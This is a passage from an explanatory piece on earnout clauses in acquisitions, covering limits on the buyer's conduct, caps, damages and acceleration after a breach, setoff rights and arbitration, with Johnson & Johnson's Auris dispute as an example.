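Sellers would prefer to restrict how the buyer runs the business. According to Goulston & Storrs, buyers rarely agree to maximise the earnout or even to continue past practice. Mondaq's *Earning Your Earnouts* describes a typical compromise, in which the contract barred the buyer only from diverting or deferring revenue with the intent of reducing the earnout. The buyer can otherwise run the business as it likes, and the seller has to prove the buyer's intent. The "priority" standard in the Auris contract gave the sellers more protection,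 but it led to a long trial about how Johnson & Johnson treats its other devices.

A cap on the earnout limits what the buyer can save by missing the target. It also limits how much disagreement the earnout can bridge. In the example above, any cap below $55 million prevents the sale.

When a buyer breaches, nobody can observe whether the company would have met its target with proper effort. CRA reports that Delaware courts have therefore awarded the seller's lost expected value, which requires a judge to decide how likely the company was to meet the target. The parties signed an earnout so that they would not have to agree on that probability. For the $80 million earnout, the seller would claim 0.8 × 80 = $64 million and the buyer would concede 0.4 × 80 = $32 million.

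An acceleration clause, which makes the full earnout due on a breach, avoids that choice. But it pays the seller $80 million even if the product was failing anyway, so a seller who no longer expects the product to succeed gains by finding a breach. Acceleration when the company changes hands is discussed more often than it is used. Goulston & Storrs find it in fewer than a third of earnout contracts.

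More than half of earnouts let the buyer deduct its own claims against the seller from what it owes. A deposit would hold Alice and Bob to a single bet, but in an earnout the party that may want to renege keeps the money unless it agrees to place it with a trustee. A buyer and seller usually deal only once, so the prospect of future bets does little to make the buyer honor the deal.

Finally, the parties can agree to send disputes to a private arbitrator. They avoid a public trial but usually give up any real chance of appeal. An appeal saved Johnson & Johnson a large part of the original award. In five of the 21 court opinions that Quinn found, sellers were trying to escape such a clause, and the courts sent all five disputes to arbitration. Because arbitrators rarely publish their decisions, most of what researchers know about how earnouts fail comes from disputes that reached a court.
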